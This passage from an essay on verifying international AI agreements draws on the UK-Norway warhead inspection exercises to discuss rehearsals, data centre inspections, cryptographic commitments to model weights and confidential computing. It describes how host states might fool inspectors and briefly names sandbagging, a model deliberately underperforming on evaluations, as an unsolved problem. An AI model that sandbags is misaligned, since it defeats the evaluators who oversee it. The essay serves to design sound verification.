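Baker and colleagues discuss this method, called partial re-execution, and its weaknesses. Repeated calculations may agree only approximately, and a host might invent a training history that passes the check. They also want tests that can detect data or code designed to deceive the inspectors. A rehearsal could include real attempts at such deception. The exercises at Kjeller had no team trying to defeat the verification system, but *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) calls for exercises that include one.

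With an open model, the organisers can also reveal the right answer at the end, as in the Rocky Ridge tests, without leaving any country out. Everyone could compare the inspectors' verdicts with what the hosts had done, and calculate how often the inspectors missed a violation or accused an honest host. Estimating these rates would take many rounds. Even inspectors who caught 30 out of 30 attempted violations could say with 95 per cent confidence only that they would miss fewer than about one in ten.

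A rehearsal on a small model would still leave out the problems of scale. In a cluster of a few dozen chips, an undeclared job that uses a tenth of them is easy to notice. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a job using the same number would be hidden by breakdowns, maintenance and ordinary variations in power use. A successful rehearsal would therefore be good evidence that the procedure can check a declared training run, but weak evidence that it can find an undeclared one.

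### Putting the smaller country's data centre under inspection

A role swap like the one at Kjeller could be useful for AI, even though no treaty makes it necessary. A country without a leading laboratory could offer a university or government computing centre, and specialists from a country with such laboratories could act as inspectors. No company would have to risk its best model, and the visitors would learn how little an inspector can conclude when the host withholds a wiring plan. They might take this into account when they next drew up rules for their own sites.

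In an AI exercise, the hosts could also avoid the guesswork that the Norwegians faced in 2008. They could protect something of real value to them, such as a model trained on hospital records, so they would know exactly what they feared to lose. Afterwards, the inspectors could write down everything they had learned about the model, and the hosts could compare this with what they had meant to hide. This would measure how well the hosts' restrictions worked, whereas in 2009 the hosts could only say that they were satisfied.

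The swap could also involve real inspections. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Non-proliferation inspections began with research reactors and later extended to all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. For AI, Baker recommends starting early with a limited inspection system, designed so that governments can close its gaps quickly when they have the will. Smaller countries could volunteer their own data centres as the first sites. Inspectors would then gain experience, and governments would set precedents, before anyone asked to enter a leading laboratory.

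Such an experiment would not oblige larger countries to follow. A state with a modest computing centre gives up little by opening it to inspectors, just as Luvania would have given up little if Torland had asked for a return visit. A great power could praise the experiment and still refuse to open its own centres.

### Inside a data centre

Inspectors could begin visiting data centres without any new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors counting the chips and setting up cameras to make sure none leave. They argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. Harack and colleagues expect intensive inspections at first and occasional ones later, when the host replaces equipment, when the inspecting party raises a suspicion, or at random.

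An inspector would learn less by looking around a data centre than around a weapons plant. The shape of a warhead component can be secret and an inspector can remember it, whereas nobody can memorise a model's billions of weights by looking at the cabinets that hold them. Covers and marked zones would therefore matter less, although wiring and cooling might still be sensitive. Searches for hidden electronics would matter more, and sensors that the inspectors leave behind would need particular care. Harack and colleagues cite research showing that readings of a chip's power use, taken a thousand times a second, can leak the data it is processing. Averages do not carry the same danger, so even a power meter needs something like an information barrier that releases only averages.

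Of the restrictions that ruined the 2010 visit, inspectors at a data centre could tolerate the time limit but not confinement to a marked walkway. Suppose that four inspectors again had 75 minutes, and that each could check one eight-chip server every minute. They would cover 300 servers, or 2,400 chips, a small part of a data centre with 100,000. But if one server in 20 were not as declared, a random sample of 300 would contain about 15 such servers. If the inspectors had to stay on a marked walkway, the host would know in advance which servers they could reach.

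Inspectors could also look for hidden rooms by checking a facility's design and visiting it during construction, a practice Baker and colleagues borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Heireng and Enger had wanted the same for warheads, but delegates in 2011 expected the cost to be prohibitive. AI companies are already building new data centres, so inspectors would only need to be invited before the walls were finished. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware. This addresses a problem the Norwegians met in 2010, when many of the hosts' refusals were meant to protect the surrounding site rather than the bomb.

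Some judgements may need a person. Harack and colleagues describe an assessor who acts as a human information barrier, working in the neutral data centre, seeing only the material that the host has agreed to show, and reporting a single yes or no. Because the assessor's memory can't be wiped afterwards like a computer's, they consider barring the assessor from working for any government or major AI company for some years. At the extreme, the assessor would live in isolation, which they think unworkable in most cases. A citizen of a third country might be more acceptable to both sides, but would face the same restrictions and could tell their own government only the yes or no.

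This kind of controlled access has commercial precedents. According to Harack and colleagues, Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine sensitive source code in closely guarded rooms. The companies wanted to sell products to those governments, which gave the inspecting side some leverage that Norway never had over Britain.

### Is this the model they declared?

The initialization problem also arises with AI, where inspectors would need to confirm that the model or workload the host presents is the one it declared. Scher and Thiergart count this among the main difficulties of checking another country's models. A host could submit a cautious model for testing and give its army or customers a different one.

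Cryptographic commitments, which Perry and Zhukov proposed for warhead records, are more powerful for AI models. A commitment to a warhead record binds a state only to what it has written about the weapon, but an AI model is itself data, so a state can commit to the model directly.

Harack and colleagues build their main proposal on this. Equipment in the host's data centre calculates commitments to the data involved in its computing, including the code and the weights, and sends the commitments to the inspecting party. Later the host takes the data to the neutral centre. If the data match the commitments, the inspectors know that they are testing what ran on those chips. Custody can also begin during training, whereas the inspectors in 2009 complained that theirs began too late. The equipment that calculates the commitments then becomes the target for attack, so both sides have a reason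 to help build it.

A match does not show that the host has no other model, and this problem is harder to solve for AI than for warheads. Heireng and Enger could fall back on removing one weapon's worth of plutonium from the host's stocks. Deleting a model achieves nothing comparable if somebody has kept a copy. Chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium, since they are physical, scarce and hard to copy. Baker and colleagues base their whole scheme on accounting for the use of chips, partly because data and algorithms take up so little space.

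Testing the right model can also give a misleading result. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could, among the unsolved problems of evaluation. A warhead cannot change its gamma-ray emissions in response to an inspection, so the Initiative offers no lessons on this problem.

### What institutes and companies do now

Governments have already begun to test AI models together. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI UK US memorandum of understanding* sets out the British and American AI institutes' plans to develop shared methods and infrastructure for evaluating models, explore staff exchanges, and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Using a public model served some of the same purpose as the cobalt, since the two teams could compare their methods without exposing a company's secrets. But shared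 methods alone do not give either institute access to a company's unreleased models.

AI companies set the terms on which outsiders can examine their models. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that developers generally let outside evaluators question a model and read its answers, but not examine its training data, algorithms or weights. This access is similar to that of the inspectors at Kjeller, who saw a coloured light and not a spectrum, except that AI evaluators can ask many questions of their own choosing. The evaluators usually cannot confirm for themselves that the model they are questioning is the one the company will release.

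Harack describes a demonstration by Britain's AI Security Institute, the non-profit OpenMined and the American company Anthropic. The participants inspected one another's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without revealing the data. They used technology related to confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that lets agreed code work on hidden data and releases only the result. Harack thinks this approach could be used widely today, and that companies would benefit because customers could trust their claims. Countries that import AI could, for instance, ask for proof that a service cannot keep their data.

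Harack does not think that present versions are safe enough for secrets that a great power badly wants. In an unequal partnership, the small country has to worry that the host will forge the result, because the host keeps the chips in its own building and may have some of the world's best hackers. The host has less to fear from the small country than from a third power that might steal secrets through it.

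Britain owned the warheads in its work with Norway, but with AI it is closer to being the outsider. Google DeepMind is based in London, yet the institute depends on American companies for many of the models it most wants to test. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, a newsletter post by tomsmilton, states that the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Britain had no right to this access, just as Norway had no right to inspect a British warhead. If the post is correct, institutes in all the remaining countries had to rely on what others told them about Mythos.

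tomsmilton attributes Britain's position to an early start and to technical staff who came from American developers for a spell in government. Most countries would struggle to recruit such people. Norway, however, had no direct experience of nuclear disarmament when it joined the work on warheads, and contributed what its institutes already knew. A country that cannot match the laboratories' knowledge of models could specialise in tamper-evident enclosures, sensors or the security of simple chips. In their July 2025 report, Baker and colleagues wrote that most of the technical problems on their list were receiving little or no work as of early that year. They knew of $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices and expected a further $2–10 million for related hardware, sums that a small government could match.
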